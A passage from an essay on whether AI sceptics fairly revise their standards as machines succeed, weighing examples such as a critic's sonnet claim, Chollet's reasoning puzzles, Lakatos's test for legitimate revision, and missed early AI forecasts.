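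In 2009 Marsh praised a memoir about growing up in an orphanage, then withdrew the praise when she learned that the author had made it all up. This is some evidence that the life behind a text mattered to her before chatbots could write. It also gives her a reason for her new view that doesn't depend on the machine's success. The comparison is imperfect, because the memoirist lied about his life and a chatbot's sonnet needn't deceive anyone.

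Her essay does a poor job of admitting error. It begins "As I have always said", but she had said that no machine's sonnet would move her, and one did. Hofstadter admitted error properly when he openly gave up his claim about chess.

Marsh's new claim is compatible with any sonnet a machine might write. This is normal for an attribution claim, but the claim should still rule something out. Suppose a bored professional writes a verse for a sympathy card without meaning a word of it. By Marsh's definition, the verse isn't a poem, even if it makes people cry. If she calls it a poem but denies that the chatbot's sonnet is one, she is applying some other rule, possibly just that machines don't count.

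A self-described critic of the idea that computers think, writing in The American Scholar, reads Lovelace as saying that a computer can do *all* that we know how to order it to do. He therefore expects machines to keep performing amazing feats, and he will keep insisting that they aren't thinking. His position is consistent, so he doesn't have to retreat when machines succeed, but it also means that no feat could change his mind.

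In a post, gus1365199 proposes a stricter test, taken from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, under which a critic may change her standard if the new one makes predictions that could fail. Astronomers who trusted Newton's theory made a revision of this kind when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Earlier astronomers who put the Earth at the center of the universe had kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which fit old observations without predicting new ones.

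The post's example of a fair reviser is the AI researcher François Chollet. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and published a set of puzzles to measure it. The best systems scored about 5%. After an OpenAI model reached about 80% in late 2024, a second set followed, and models came close to human level on it in about a year. A third set came out in March 2026, and the leading models that spring scored below 1%. Each set tested a prediction that machines could prove wrong. But Chollet also has to accept that, by his own definition, each success is some evidence that the machines are intelligent.

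Marsh could also predict that readers who know a chatbot wrote a sonnet will not want to reread it a year later.

Some people doubt that critics like Marsh ever have an independent reason. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* compares the charge that language models only mimic people with Thomas Jefferson's dismissal of the enslaved African poet Phillis Wheatley as a mere imitator. The comparison is a good warning. All poets learn partly by imitation, so anyone can use the charge against a writer they have already decided to exclude. But Wheatley was human, and there was every reason to think that she wrote as other poets do. Critics of language models can point to real differences in how the models learn and what they are made of, though they still have to explain why those differences matter.

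Marsh's revision is partly fair. She was evasive in hiding a failed forecast, but she had cared about the lives behind texts long before 2025. How honestly she reached her view doesn't determine whether it is correct, so none of this settles whether a poem has to be a message between mortals.

The same questions apply to people who lower a standard. Pearson and colleagues want a definition of creativity that doesn't exclude AI or treat what it does as pseudo-creativity. One of their main reasons is that generative AI has heavily strained older intuitions about the word "creative". That reason depends on the machines' success, so their proposal does poorly on the fourth question, though it could still be right. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* makes the opposite complaint to McCorduck's. It argues that game-playing programs have led people to reduce "play" to making permitted moves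 in order to win, although anyone who has played poker with friends knows that play involves more than that.

### How many people's opinions become one retreat

Deni Ellis Béchard begins the Scientific American article *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* with a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The friend may be right, but the "we" in the title groups together people who never agreed with one another.

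To show that somebody retreated, a historian has to compare what the same person said before and after a machine succeeded. Comparing different people's statements can mislead. In 1958, for example, Polanyi thought a machine could play a routine game of chess, and he wasn't impressed. In 1979 Hofstadter thought a chess program able to beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent. If someone in 1997 shared Polanyi's view, sceptics as a group would seem to have abandoned Hofstadter's position, even if that person had never held it.

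People also tend to remember claims that failed in an entertaining way. Dreyfus's loss to a chess program, after he had belittled such programs, is much better known than Lucas's expectation that machines would outdo human minds in nearly all respects, or Searle's assumption that his room would answer perfectly. Lucas's and Searle's claims made no news when machines improved, because the improvement didn't contradict them.

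Histories of these claims often leave out over-optimistic forecasts. Simon and Newell's forecasts for 1967 all missed their date. American Heritage quotes Simon's promise, from the 1960s, that by 1985 machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Minsky said in 1967 that "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." People who doubted those dates were right. A complete history would include these missed deadlines as well as the many sceptics who said "never" about things that machines now do every day.
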